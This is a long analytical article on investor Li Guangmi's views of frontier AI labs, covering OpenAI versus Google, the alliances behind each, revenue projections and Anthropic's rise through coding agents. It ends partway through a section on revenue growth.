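# Li Guangmi on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the competition among frontier AI labs

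## Who is Li Guangmi, and how does he judge AI companies?

Li Guangmi (李广密) is a Chinese technology investor and the founder and chief executive of Shixiang (拾象), an investment and research firm in Beijing. He comments regularly on the competition among frontier labs, the companies whose AI models are among the most capable. He most often discusses OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Elon Musk's xAI, and Facebook's owner, Meta. Most of this commentary comes from a recurring podcast series, the global large-model quarterly review (全球大模型季报), in which Li and the journalist Zhang Xiaojun discuss what the labs have done in recent months and who is ahead.

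### Li and Shixiang

Li joined the technology and media team of Sequoia China, the venture capital firm now called HongShan, after graduating in 2015, and founded Shixiang in late 2019. These dates come from *Shixiang Capital*, a profile that the venture fund F4 Fund compiled largely from public reports and last updated in September 2026. The profile lists Shixiang's assets at $1.5 billion and its staff at between 11 and 50. Shixiang buys stakes in technology companies that are already large, sometimes from existing shareholders, rather than backing founders at the start. Its money comes from Chinese entrepreneurs and internet companies that want to own technology businesses around the world.

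The firm also publishes research as Overseas Unicorns (海外独角兽), including nearly 200 long reports and a podcast. Zhong Kaiqi, who leads Shixiang's AI research, writes and presents much of this work with Li. An early example is a February 2024 interview with Yang Zhilin, founder of the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, published in English as ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*. Li and two other interviewers asked in their headline how a newly founded company could surpass OpenAI, and they pressed Yang on whether a start-up short of chips could train a large model at all.

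### The quarterly review

Zhang Xiaojun (张小珺) is a financial journalist who covers Chinese technology companies and investors. The show's own description, in Pod Engine's *张小珺Jùn|商业访谈录*, promises conversations of two to seven hours and lists thirteen journalism awards for its host. It began in April 2022 and had reached 161 episodes by October 2026. The quarterly review is one strand of it, with Li as the returning guest:

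- The fourth review dealt with reinforcement learning, a training method explained below.
- The fifth dealt with AI products in 2025.
- The sixth and seventh also belong to 2025.
- The eighth came out on 24 December 2025, according to StationLM's *张小珺Jùn|商业访谈录*. In it Li described AI spending as a war, not a bubble, with two alliances forming around OpenAI and Google.
- The ninth came out on 14 April 2026. Its title groups OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the "big three" (御三家), and Li made the case in it for coding as the field that mattered most.

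Zhang introduced the eighth as the third year of their year-end conversations, so the first would have been at the end of 2023. The three newest episodes on Pod Engine, from 3 September to 21 October 2026, all have guests other than Li.

### Capability and the three paradigms

Li judges an AI lab by how capable its models are, how many people use its products and how often, what revenue that use can bring, what data the lab has that rivals lack, who works there, and how much computing power it can pay for. He has never set these tests out as a formal scorecard, but they can be seen in his arguments, most fully in the eighth review, 张小珺Jùn|商业访谈录's *127. 大模型季报跨年对谈* (2025).

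Li puts capability first because the size of the market depends on it. When Zhang asked whether AI could really justify its cost by replacing labour, Li said that depended on how capable the models became. After that, he said, it depends on whether the AI or the person is cheaper, and the AI's cost is essentially electricity. He thought it highly certain that existing methods could make models smarter than the great majority of white-collar workers. A lab that falls behind in capability therefore loses access to a market much larger than that for software subscriptions.

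Li sorts the sources of a model's capability into three "paradigms". In pre-training, a model learns by predicting the next token, a small unit of text, across an enormous body of material. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to the high-scoring attempts. Online learning, which others call continual learning, would let a model keep learning from use after its initial training. Li described it as self-directed and more efficient, with the model learning faster from less data.

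Li compared pre-training to oil, the established bulk supply of energy, and reinforcement learning to newer energy technologies, which are promising but smaller. Reinforcement learning depends on firms such as Surge AI and Mercor for data made by human experts. He compared online learning to nuclear fusion, which would supply an enormous amount of energy if it worked. He put pre-training at about 70 to 80 percent and reinforcement learning at about 30 to 50 percent, apparently meaning how much of each method's potential the labs had already used.

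The third paradigm matters to his judgement of companies because it would turn users into a technical advantage. Li argued that the mobile internet grew ten times as large as the desktop internet because people used it every day, and companies learned their preferences from those interactions. An AI that learned online would absorb human intelligence from people's experience in the same way, and the lab with the most active users would have the most to learn from. He cautioned that the method still needed better foundations, including models that can handle longer text at once and efficient ways to adjust a model without retraining all of it. Until those exist, a large audience brings a lab money and some useful data, but use alone does not improve its model.

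### Why a top score says little

Labs advertise new models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. The model with the highest score is called "state of the art". Li gives such results little weight on their own. The labs take turns in the lead, so a first place may last only until a rival's next release. He also thinks a lab chooses which abilities to improve by adding the relevant data. If he is right, a high score on a mathematics test, for example, partly reflects the lab's decision to focus on mathematics, and is a poor guide to how the model will do on tasks it wasn't prepared for.

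His third reason is financial, and his example is Meta. He said in the eighth review that another state-of-the-art model from Meta would amount to handing in homework, and that only a hit product on the scale of ChatGPT could support its spending. By his figures, Meta had about $50 billion in cash and expected capital spending of about $120 billion in 2026, mostly on data centres and chips.

This is a good argument against treating a single score as conclusive, but a weaker one for usage as the better measure of a model. People stay with a product out of habit, or because it came with their phone, so a weaker model with good distribution can keep its users for years. Investors can use usage data to judge a company's commercial position, but benchmarks remain useful evidence of the underlying model's quality, especially when several independent ones give similar results.

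### Use, revenue, data, talent and computing power

Li most often cites daily active users, the number of people who open a product on a given day, as a measure of use. In December 2025 he put ChatGPT at roughly 480 to 500 million and Gemini at about 90 million. He also compares daily with monthly users, because people are more attached to a product they open every day than to one they try occasionally.

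Li makes rough revenue estimates starting from the number of users. For OpenAI in 2030, he assumes about 4 billion users. If 10 percent of them subscribe at $200 a year, OpenAI would have 400 million paying customers and $80 billion in annual revenue from them. Li thought this very reasonable because Microsoft Office already has some 300 to 400 million paying users. He conceded that employers pay for many of those, which weakens the comparison a good deal, because a company buying a tool for its staff is a different customer from a person deciding whether to spend $200. The assumption of 4 billion users, about half of humanity, is even bolder. Still, the calculation shows what would have to be true for OpenAI's spending to make sense.

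Li presses start-ups hardest on whether they have data that rivals lack. He said a model's strengths go back to the mix of data at the start of its training, so anyone building a model or an AI product should ask what distinctive data they hold beyond what gives everyone the same general abilities. He called this the most critical point. Among the large labs, this test favours companies with a popular product, because their users generate data that nobody else can buy.

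On talent, Li traces rival labs back to the OpenAI teams their founders came from. He describes Anthropic as OpenAI's old scaling team, which worked on making models larger. He sees Safe Superintelligence, the company of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, as the pre-training team, and Thinking Machines as the team that refined ChatGPT after its initial training. He thought it significant that OpenAI had split three or four times and remained strong. The same history could also suggest that OpenAI has trouble keeping its most important people.

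Computing power limits everything else, because training and serving models both require many specialised chips. Li also moves from commentary towards advocacy on this subject. In the opening minutes of the eighth review, one of the two speakers says the podcast is largely meant to urge Chinese technology companies to buy more chips and give young researchers more chances to use them.

These tests can produce different rankings, and Li gives no rule for weighing them. Anthropic has far fewer consumers than OpenAI, but it sells coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct software over many steps with little supervision, to customers who each pay much more. It therefore ranks well behind OpenAI on daily users but may not on revenue or specialised data. Li deals with the uncertainty as an investor would, by recommending a basket of several labs. In December 2025 he said the technology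 changes too fast to pick the final winner, and recalled that Google had looked very good to him for a while and that now OpenAI did. He keeps a notional portfolio of this kind, and its changing weights are the closest he comes to ranking the labs. Zhang calls it his AGI index, after artificial general intelligence, the hoped-for AI that could match people across most intellectual work.

### The contest to become "the next Google"

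In the fifth review, Li held that ChatGPT, Anthropic, xAI and others were converging on the same goal, to become "the next Google". Billions of people start with Google's search engine when they want to find or buy something, and the company's advertising business depends on that habit. If AI assistants become the starting point instead, the owner of the leading assistant will hold a similarly valuable position. Under this thesis, the differences between the labs' products matter less than they seem to, because the labs are all competing for that position.

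According to F4 Fund's summary, Shixiang's quarterly report had turned by August 2025 to how the labs' technical roadmaps were diverging. In December Li said OpenAI was betting on consumers, Anthropic on coding and agents, and the newest labs on the next training method. But he also compared ChatGPT and coding to the books Amazon sold in its early years. Selling books gave Amazon warehouses, deliveries and customers, and it then added one kind of product after another. A lab that begins with programmers might likewise end up serving everyone.

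The analogy doesn't show whether the expansion will happen. Amazon's warehouses could hold toys as easily as books, whereas a lab that excels at code still has to win over people who never write any. ChatGPT's lead in daily users matters more than almost anything else if most users settle on one general assistant, as they did with Google in search. But a lab can do very well without that kind of dominance if the market divides by type of work.

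### An investor's evidence

Shixiang has invested in some of the industry Li assesses, though the extent is hard to establish. It has reportedly invested more than $1 billion in over 20 private technology companies. F4 Fund's profile names only ByteDance, SpaceX, Epic Games and DeepSeek, so the list doesn't include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. F4 Fund treats Li's remarks about Anthropic as commentary because it found no confirmed stake in the company, but at least sixteen holdings are unnamed, so Shixiang could still have one.

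Three of the named holdings are relevant to his judgments of AI companies. SpaceX has owned xAI since February 2026, so any SpaceX shares Shixiang still held then became an indirect stake in one of the labs he rates. ByteDance trains its own models. DeepSeek is a Chinese frontier lab, and Shixiang reportedly invested 1.5 billion yuan (about $210 million) in DeepSeek's first outside funding round in mid-2026. Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) reports that the round raised about 50 billion yuan at a valuation of more than 350 billion yuan. Shixiang's investment would therefore be about 3 percent of the round and give it about 0.4 percent of the company.

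TrendForce, a market research firm, reported that investors in that deal must hold their shares for five years, and that most outside investors get no votes but receive privileged financial information. So Shixiang would have a reason to speak well of DeepSeek until 2031, and would know things it could not share openly. The deal came after the April 2026 review, so this conflict of interest mainly affects what Li has said since the deal.

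Shixiang also has a more general interest that could affect all the reviews. Its clients pay it to find technology companies worth owning, so it benefits from the view that AI spending is a race nobody can safely leave. Li's opinions on the industry as a whole therefore need more outside support than his comparisons between labs in which he has no known stake. A low rating for xAI would go against Shixiang's apparent interest, so it deserves more trust than a high one. Li's position also has advantages, since he talks to founders and researchers, and having to decide where to put money tends to discourage idle opinions.

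### A spoken record

Li makes most of these judgements in conversations of an hour or more, speaking Mandarin with some English mixed in. He rounds his figures and seldom says where they come from. Shixiang's written reports are more careful, but a team writes them, so they may not fully reflect what Li himself thinks.

Machine transcripts add further errors. StationLM uses software to transcribe and summarise episodes, and its version of the December 2025 review switches between Chinese and meaningless English without marking who is speaking. The worst errors are in the numbers, because Chinese counts in units of ten thousand (万) and a hundred million (亿). The software turned Meta's $120 billion into $1.2 trillion in the summary, and gave Cursor, a coding company worth billions, a valuation of "$10K+". It also presented Li's percentages for pre-training and reinforcement learning as shares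 of a model's capability, even though the upper figures add up to 130 percent.

Some figures in the transcript can be recovered. ChatGPT's daily users appear as "4.8 million to 5 million" and Gemini's as "9000". Restoring the Chinese units gives 480 to 500 million and 90 million, a ratio consistent with the five- or sixfold lead Li mentions elsewhere in the conversation. Where no such check is possible, the passages that survive in clear Chinese are a safer guide to what he meant than the English summaries.

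## Why did he see OpenAI and Google as the main rivals?

In the eighth quarterly review, from December 2025, Li argued that AI had become a war, with OpenAI and Google leading the two sides. The same month, *Four key questions about OpenAI vs Google* (Oreskovic, 2025) also paired the two companies, calling their contest "the high-stakes tech matchup of 2026". Li also had a theory of why other companies would end up on one side or the other.

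### A war and not a bubble

Zhang asked Li whether he saw signs of a bubble. Li said he wasn't worried about one, because AI was a new weapon and the spending was a war. Investors in a bubble buy because they expect prices to rise and stop when they lose that confidence, while each side in a war spends because of what it would lose if defeated. Google, for example, has to defend its search engine against AI assistants, even if assistants earn less than search does.

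Li expected many participants to lose their money. His argument explains why the spending would continue, but much of it could still be wasted. Each rival can have good reason to build data centres, even if together they build more than customers will pay for. The comparison with war also has a weak point, since a government can tax its citizens to keep fighting, while OpenAI depends on investors who are free to leave.

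The brokerage Soochow Securities argued in a January report, 东吴证券 (2026), that there were bubbles in parts of the industry but no systemic one. It worried about businesses that borrow heavily to buy chips and rent them out. It compared them to property developers, except that chips go out of date faster than buildings. This is more persuasive than Li's general denial of a bubble. Google has a reason to keep spending because it needs to defend search, but that doesn't help an indebted company that rents out chips once Google has enough of its own.

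The technology critic Ed Zitron also put OpenAI at the centre of the industry in a July 2026 essay, *Let AI Burn*, but took the opposite view to Li's of the outcome. According to the Chinese summary in 財經會議圈's *大空頭1.5萬字長文引爭論*, Zitron thinks the AI bubble is essentially an OpenAI bubble, because investors' faith in the industry rests on that company's growth. He compares a failure of OpenAI to that of Lehman Brothers, the bank whose collapse in 2008 exposed how fragile the financial system was.

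### How the two alliances form

In Li's view, when either Google or OpenAI grows stronger, other companies form an alliance against it. Chipmakers, cloud companies and smaller labs do not want to depend on a single winner, so they help its most credible rival. This would make it hard for either company to defeat the other.

OpenAI's supply deals in 2025 fit the pattern. Two analysts at Guosen Securities, 张 and 刘 (2025), in *OpenAI的软硬件生态布局与进展*, listed the main ones:

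- SoftBank and Oracle joined OpenAI in Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion over four years on 10 gigawatts of AI data centres.
- Nvidia agreed to invest $100 billion, tied to another 10 gigawatts of its chips.
- AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy 160 million AMD shares at one cent each, in return for OpenAI's promise to install 6 gigawatts of AMD chips. Exercising the whole right would cost OpenAI $1.6 million.
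- Broadcom took a $10 billion order for custom chips, with production planned for 2026.

Nvidia and AMD have an obvious motive for helping OpenAI, because Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and a victory for Google could leave less of the market to them. 张 and 刘 describe the alliance as a closed loop in which OpenAI and its suppliers share the risks and returns. That makes the alliance hard to leave. If OpenAI could not pay, its suppliers would lose both a large customer and part of their investment, which is the danger behind Zitron's comparison with Lehman.

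It is clearer that the camps exist than which companies belong to each. 东吴证券 put OpenAI, Nvidia and Microsoft on one side and Anthropic, Google and Amazon on the other. This makes Anthropic an ally of Google, although the two sell competing models. Allies in this sense share money and chips but can still compete for customers and staff.

### Why only OpenAI could challenge Google

Li called OpenAI the only company with a chance of challenging Google, mainly because people had formed a habit of using ChatGPT. He said ChatGPT had five to six times as many daily users as Gemini and had reached about 1.4 billion monthly users within three years. He also said the split, apparently between Google Search and ChatGPT, had moved from 95:5 to 85:15. If that reading is right, people were already using ChatGPT for some of what they used to search for on Google.

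His figures also suggest that ChatGPT's users were more attached to it than Gemini's were. About 10 percent of Gemini's monthly users opened it on a given day, against 25 percent for ChatGPT. The 25 percent does not fit his other figures, because 480 to 500 million daily users out of 1.4 billion monthly ones is about 35 percent, but ChatGPT is well ahead at either ratio.

Outside counts support the scale of ChatGPT's audience, though not Li's exact number. A research note from the Bank of China, 中国银行 (2025), gave ChatGPT around 200 million daily users on the web and 184 million on phones. Some people use both, so the total is at most about 384 million. The note came out in the autumn, and phone use had more than quadrupled in a year, so Li's figure of 480 million by December is plausible. *爆發式增長與生態重塑* (2026), published in the trade magazine CompoTech Asia, reported more than 800 million weekly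 users for ChatGPT in October 2025 and 750 million monthly users for Gemini in January 2026. Li's figure of 90 million daily Gemini users would be 12 percent of that monthly total, close to the ratio he gave.

Google's place in Li's pair also depended on its technology and resources, and on the search business that OpenAI was trying to take, because user numbers alone would not have made it the main rival. CompoTech Asia also reported that Doubao, ByteDance's assistant, had passed 100 million daily users in China, more than Li's figure for Gemini. *Google raises AI stakes as OpenAI struggles to stay on top* (Wrede, 2025) ranked Gemini fifth by monthly users in October 2025, with three Chinese products between it and ChatGPT.

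Li credited OpenAI with better product sense than Google. OpenAI did build well on the early lead ChatGPT gave it, but it owed that lead partly to a false rumour. According to 虎嗅网's *十年仇怨与一生的死敌* (2026), OpenAI had meant to release a chat product in early 2023, after more work on GPT-4. In mid-November 2022 it heard that Anthropic was about to launch a chatbot, and within two weeks it put a chat interface on the finished GPT-3.5 model. Anthropic had nothing ready for the public. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had held back an early version of Claude because he feared setting off an uncontrolled race.

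Users can also drop a habit when a better product appears, but an assistant that has learned their work and preferences is harder to replace than a search box, because a new product lacks that information. Li pointed to memory, the feature that lets an assistant draw on earlier conversations, and cited OpenAI's Mark Chen on its importance to the company's next products.

### The revenue estimate for 2030

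Li estimated $80 billion from 400 million subscribers, in one of the few passages of the review that survive in clear Chinese. He also seems to have assumed that ChatGPT would have 1.5 billion daily users, so subscribers would equal more than a quarter of that number.

The machine transcript leaves out the Chinese unit of 100 million from the other amounts. It gives OpenAI's revenue forecast for 2030 as "2,000" and the five-year total as "5,000", meaning $200 billion and $500 billion.

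| Amount in Li's argument | US dollars |
|---|---|
| Subscriptions in 2030, his own estimate | 80 billion |
| All OpenAI revenue in 2030, the forecast he cited | over 200 billion |
| All OpenAI revenue over five years | about 500 billion |
| OpenAI's computing commitments | 1.4 trillion |

The restored units can be checked against the forecast by 张 and 刘, who expected OpenAI's revenue to grow from $13 billion in 2025 to about $200 billion in 2030. At a steady growth rate of about 73 percent a year, revenue from 2026 to 2030 would total some $440 billion, not far from the $500 billion in the table.

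Subscriptions would therefore supply only 40 percent of the 2030 forecast, and OpenAI would have to earn the other $120 billion from advertising, business customers or products that don't exist yet. Li answered doubters by saying that nobody expected Amazon's cloud business to become so large in its early years, and that nobody foresaw in 2023 how fast the AI labs would grow. Those cases show that forecasts can be far too low, but not that this one is, because people are much more likely to remember businesses that beat expectations than ones that fell short.

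The most doubtful assumption is that 10 percent of users would subscribe. CompoTech Asia estimated that about 30 million professionals paid for large-model products worldwide, or 2 to 3 percent of users, and that companies paid for another 8 million or so seats. Li's forecast would require OpenAI to have 400 million subscribers, more than ten times as many paying customers as the whole industry had. If only 3 percent of his projected 4 billion users subscribed, they would bring in $24 billion a year. Many of the people who don't yet use OpenAI's products also live in countries where $200 a year is a lot of money.

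Even the full $500 billion covers little more than a third of the $1.4 trillion in commitments, before OpenAI pays for anything else. Li accepted that this was a serious problem but thought it would come later. He expected OpenAI's cash to last two to three years, apparently because of reports that it was raising about $100 billion at a valuation of about $800 billion. The transcript dates the heaviest burden to "2018", probably a mishearing of 2028. He also recalled a podcast whose host asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, how the company would pay. Altman offered to find a buyer for the host's shares, which suggests there was demand for the stock but doesn't explain how OpenAI would meet its commitments.

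### The people who left OpenAI

In the fourth review, no statement that can be traced to Li deals with OpenAI's leadership turmoil or its loss of researchers. In the eighth, he mentions OpenAI's repeated splits, but the transcript is garbled after the words "fallen apart" (分崩离析). He probably went on to say that the company stayed strong anyway, since that fits the rest of his argument.

The first of these breaks produced Anthropic. At the end of 2020, according to 虎嗅网, Amodei asked to report directly to OpenAI's board and never to work with co-founder Greg Brockman again. Altman failed to persuade him to stay, and Amodei left with his sister Daniela and five close colleagues. They founded Anthropic early the next year. When OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023, Amodei turned down an offer to become chief executive and merge the two companies.

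OpenAI released ChatGPT after the first break and kept growing after the second, so Li had reason to think it could survive such losses. But departures do more harm when people go to a competitor. In 2026 both of the labs Li saw as the main rivals lost a famous scientist to Anthropic. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, joined first, followed by John Jumper of Google DeepMind, who shared a Nobel Prize with its head, Demis Hassabis. 哈佛商业评论's *国内谁最可能对标Anthropic* (2026) says that recruits like Karpathy came to work as ordinary researchers, not to get executive posts, because they thought Anthropic was the closest to artificial general intelligence.

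### Google's comeback

The Information recalled that Gemini "looked like a disaster" in spring 2024 and drew widespread mockery, while OpenAI timed its own releases to upstage Google's. Gemini 3, released in November 2025, was much better at writing code, searching and making images. Palazzolo (2025), in *OpenAI CEO Warns of 'Headwinds' From Resurgent Google*, reported that Altman told colleagues in October, the month before Gemini 3's release, that Google's progress could cause "temporary economic headwinds", though he expected OpenAI to come out ahead.

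Li agreed that Google was technically strong and that Gemini had a state-of-the-art model. But he had reservations about the product, which people were slower to adopt, and no longer considered Google's shares cheap. The brokerage 东吴证券 thought OpenAI had not completed a successful large pre-training effort since GPT-4o and was relying on later refinement, whereas Gemini 3 Pro had made a real jump by learning from text, images and other media together on Google's own chips. It also thought Google's combination of TPUs, YouTube's data and the DeepMind laboratory would be hard to match. Google can fund this work from its existing business, while OpenAI has to keep raising money.

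Li's preferred measure may mislead because Google can put Gemini into products that people already open every day, and a count of visitors to the Gemini app misses those users. 中国银行 reported that Google's products and developer services handled 9.7 trillion tokens a month in April 2024 and about 1,000 trillion by the autumn of 2025. This hundredfold rise overstates the growth in users, because newer models use far more tokens for each question. 东吴证券 estimated that models that reason step by step use 5.5 times as many. Dividing by 5.5 still leaves a roughly 19-fold increase in the work done by Google's AI, which makes it unlikely that people were slow to take it up.

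Li could reply that someone who reads an AI summary above their search results has not formed a habit of using Gemini. That distinction is fair if the companies are competing to provide a general assistant, but it matters less if Google only needs to stop people from leaving search.

### OpenAI and Google in 2026

Google started the year better than OpenAI. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI had looked unstoppable until the previous autumn, when Google became the lab to beat as Gemini's models outperformed OpenAI's. In June, the newsletter *Zhipu's GLM-5.2 is the new top open model* reported that OpenAI was losing share to both Google and Anthropic. Gemini's 750 million monthly users in January also suggested that Google's reach was catching up with its technology. But the gap in daily use is harder to close. At Li's 10 percent ratio of daily to monthly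 users, even a billion monthly users would mean only 100 million daily users.

OpenAI recovered in the spring through coding, the area where Li had seen Anthropic making its bet. Henry Yin, founding partner of the Silicon Valley fund MoE Capital, said in a LatePost interview, 网易's *AI 季报 26Q2* (2026), that many developers had moved from Anthropic's Claude Code to OpenAI's Codex, especially after Anthropic limited usage and changed its prices. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 also became the first model to pass 90 percent on Terminal-Bench, a test of multi-step work with software tools, scoring 91.9 percent against 88 for Anthropic's Fable 5. Li's belief in OpenAI's resilience held up better than his reason for it, because ChatGPT's consumer audience contributed little to the recovery.

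Early in 2026, OpenAI's revenue kept pace with the forecast Li had cited. According to 財經會議圈, the accounts Zitron used show $5.7 billion in the first quarter, or about $23 billion at an annual rate. Steady growth to $200 billion in 2030 would require about $22.5 billion in 2026. OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in cash that quarter, and Zitron expected it to burn $17 billion over the full year, up from $9 billion in 2025. Cash burn of that size is compatible with Li's two or three comfortable years. Zitron's total through 2030 is more than $852 billion, so he and Li disagree less about 2026 than about whether investors will still be funding OpenAI in 2029.

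Li's claim that only OpenAI could challenge Google has held up worst. It remains reasonable for consumer assistants, but by the middle of the year 哈佛商业评论 was describing Anthropic's Mythos 5 as widely recognised as the world's strongest model. Anthropic also went public before OpenAI. Its Nasdaq listing raised $93.5 billion, which 虎嗅网 calls a world record and which is nearly as much as the $100 billion Li had expected to keep OpenAI going.

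## Why did he come to rate Anthropic's focus on coding so highly?

In December 2025 Li saw Anthropic as a specialist that sold coding and agents to businesses, while OpenAI and Google competed over the general assistant. By April 2026 he thought coding mattered more than any other field in AI, so he made Anthropic central to his account and changed how he measured success.

### A specialist in December 2025

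In the eighth review, Li cited Anthropic's bet on coding as an example of a clear strategy. StationLM's automatic summary describes Anthropic as a secondary player, but Li himself seems to have named GPT, Claude and Gemini as the three leading models. If so, he probably left Anthropic out of the main contest because it lacked a mass audience, not because he thought its model was worse.

He also appears to have expected agents to spread slowly among the general public but quickly within particular occupations, starting with programmers. His other examples were slides and spreadsheets.

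### The AGI-Next panel

On 10 January 2026, Li moderated a discussion among Chinese AI researchers at AGI-Next, a summit in Beijing. Two English translations label the speakers, so Li's views are easier to separate from other people's here than in the podcast. In Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, Li opened by saying that Silicon Valley companies had stopped pursuing every direction and begun to specialise. He gave OpenAI's video generator, Sora, as one example and said other companies were concentrating on coding or agents, but he did not name Anthropic in this opening question.

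He later discussed how long agents could work unaided. In ChinaTalk's translation, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, he says an agent could already reason in the background for three to five hours and do one or two days of human work. Researchers had told him they expected agents to do one or two weeks of human work in 2026. He thought the year might be decisive for agents' economic value.

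The praise for Anthropic came from the panel. Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, admired the company's closeness to business customers as well as its coding. He said conversations with clients had led it into finance. He had also heard from American companies that sell access to models, and many of these companies were surprised by how many tokens customers used for coding.

Yao Shunyu, who had left OpenAI for Tencent, explained why businesses pay a premium for the best model. He imagined a well-paid engineer with ten tasks a day. The best model gets nine right, while a weaker one gets five right and the engineer has to spend time fixing the rest. Among consumers, Yao said, daily use often does not rise with a model's intelligence and sometimes falls.

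This directly challenged Li's habit of judging labs by their daily users. Three months later Li held a view close to Yao's, although nothing he said on the panel shows that Yao had persuaded him.

### Coding as the "second act"

In the ninth review, in April, Li called coding the second act of AGI, presumably with the chatbot as the first. He valued code because a lab can sell it and also use it to speed up its own research.

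*阿莫迪：AI领路人* (字母榜, 2026) recounts a 2024 interview in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei had made a similar case. He expected programming to change faster than almost any other work because AI companies are full of programmers, who would adopt the tools quickly. A model can also write code, run it, look at the result and try again, a cycle that takes far longer in biology or hardware.

This cycle suits reinforcement learning, which needs a score for every attempt. A program either passes its tests or fails them, so a computer can score it. Tang Jie, founder of the Chinese lab Zhipu, gave an example at AGI-Next. Users asked Zhipu's GLM-4.5 to produce a playable version of the game Plants vs. Zombies from a single prompt, and the result was full of bugs. Zhipu then collected many programming environments and trained the model in them, which improved its coding.

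A better coding agent helps a lab's research by letting it set up more experiments and finish its next model sooner, and that model may then be a better coding agent. Amodei said that a surprising share of the difficulty in building models is software engineering. Yao told the panel that Claude had already written 95 percent of the code for its own project. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* gives the same two reasons for thinking that coding agents may be the most important technology right now.

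The second reason is weaker than the first. Researchers also need chips to run their experiments, and writing code faster doesn't give them more chips. When a lab is short of chips, the two benefits compete, because a chip serving a paying programmer is unavailable for research.

Still, if Li was right about both reasons, OpenAI and Google had to change course. A lab that fell behind in coding would lose the customers who pay most, and its research would progress more slowly than Anthropic's. Neither ChatGPT's audience nor Google's search business would make up for that. OpenAI's recovery with Codex in the spring fits this account.

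### How deliberate was Anthropic's bet?

Li's thesis can make Anthropic's success look better planned than it was. In the 2024 interview, Amodei said the company would supply models to companies like Cursor and let them find out what worked, rather than try to build its own programming environment. Around the same time, Claude Code began to spread inside Anthropic, and 字母榜 writes that even Amodei had not expected it.

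Training the model to code was more deliberate. In an internal test of repairing and extending real software, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64 percent of the problems, against 38 percent for the earlier Claude 3 Opus. 张伦可, 张昊晨 and 刘子谭 (2026) of Guosen Securities, in *从全球模型巨头的发展历程，思考模型企业的壁垒与空间*, credit Amodei's technical taste for Anthropic's growth. They argue that nobody can pick the most profitable direction in advance, so a lab does better to follow the technology and let products come from it. The history of Claude Code supports this argument.

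Many other labs also bet on coding. *拆解Anthropic* (深流研究所, 2026) attributes Anthropic's early lead to the way it connected researchers with users. In July 2023, users complained that Claude 2 was bad at following instructions, which was too vague for a researcher to act on. Dianne Penn, the company's first technical product manager, and her team read failed tasks that users had agreed to share. They found that about 80 percent of these early complaints arose because Claude could not reliably produce valid JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. One missing bracket was enough to stop an agent at its first step. The team could then give the researchers a specific fault to fix.

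### From users to tokens

Li's favourite measure in December was daily active users, but in April he looked at how many tokens customers used. The change makes sense for agents, because one person can set an agent to work for hours.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) published figures for one such job in August. OpenAI's Codex spent 52 minutes making a game and processed about 33 million tokens, which would have cost $23.28 at full prices. A count of daily users would include him once, the same as someone who asked ChatGPT for a recipe. Nine such sessions would cost more than the $200 a year that Li had assumed for a ChatGPT subscriber.

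But tokens measure how much work a model does, and customers care about the result. About 97 percent of the tokens in Willison's session were cached, meaning the model was reusing text it had already processed. Codex checked screenshots of the game but missed a bug that gave the raccoons huge black spheres. Willison had to ask for a repair, which used more tokens and so made the session look more successful by Li's new measure.

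In the same month, Willison linked to a report that companies were rushing to cut AI spending. Some of the growth in token use was probably waste, which customers will cut once they notice the bill. Harrison Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, proposes value per token as a better unit. On this view, a model with expensive tokens can cost less overall if it finishes the job in fewer attempts. Value is harder to measure than token use, so revenue is a more practical check, because customers at least had to decide the work was worth paying for.

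Li also changed his measure as the leading company changed. He moved from daily users, which put OpenAI ahead, to tokens, which put the lab with the best coding agent ahead. He had a good reason to switch, but an investor who picks a new measure for each new leader will always find that the leader deserves its place.

### Models as an operating system

Li also described models as becoming an operating system for the economy. Other programs depend on an operating system, such as Windows, to use the computer. If companies do their accounting, design and customer service through agents, those agents would depend on a model in a similar way. The model's owner could collect a small payment on a very large amount of work without making every product itself.

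Yao described something similar on the January panel, saying that business products were separating into two layers: a very strong general model, and applications built on top of it that supply the details of a particular job. Few application companies can build the lower layer. Tang warned that if an application company's agent solves a valuable problem by calling someone else's model, the model's owner may build the same ability into the model. Li asked the panel whether general agents were an opportunity for start-ups or whether the model companies would inevitably build them.

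The comparison is weak on how hard it is to switch. A program written for Windows needs extra work to run on another system, whereas many applications can send the same request to a different model. Philipp Dubach, in *Is AI Really Eating the World?*, expects applications and customer relationships to capture more of the value than companies that only supply models. He argues that labs could face a price war even over AGI if several reached it at about the same time. Cloud companies might do better, because they own the infrastructure and can sell models with other services.

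A model is harder to replace once it is tied into a company's permissions, records and working methods. The case for calling Anthropic an operating system is therefore stronger when it supplies the whole agent than when it supplies only a model, as it does to Cursor.

### Anthropic's weak points

Until Anthropic expands beyond code, it depends on programmers and their employers, who are also the customers best able to test a rival's product.

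Computing supply was the more urgent problem in April. The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) wrote that software engineers were suddenly using thousands of times more tokens, and that Anthropic could not keep up. The shortage led to more outages, and to the usage limits and price rises that helped Codex win developers. Some heavy users had been paying less for their subscriptions than Anthropic spent on serving them. Evans thought Anthropic had invested less in capacity than any other big lab, partly because it had no large consumer business to prepare for. The narrow focus Li admired had therefore helped to cause the shortage.

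Anthropic responded by buying computing capacity, and by September it had signed $517 billion of deals in 11 months, according to The Information's *OpenAI Astra Sparks AGI Debate, Anthropic Pushes Into Payments* (2026). The deals solve that problem, but the company must now keep growing to pay for the chips, which is the same risk Li accepted with OpenAI.

### Revenue and the stock-market listing

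The research group Epoch AI compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue growth since each reached $1 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, and OpenAI's 3.4-fold. If both trends continued, Anthropic would overtake OpenAI in August 2026, at about $43 billion a year. The 90 percent interval for the date ran from February 2026 to April 2027. Epoch AI also found weak evidence that Anthropic's growth had slowed to sevenfold a year after July 2025, which would delay the date to December.

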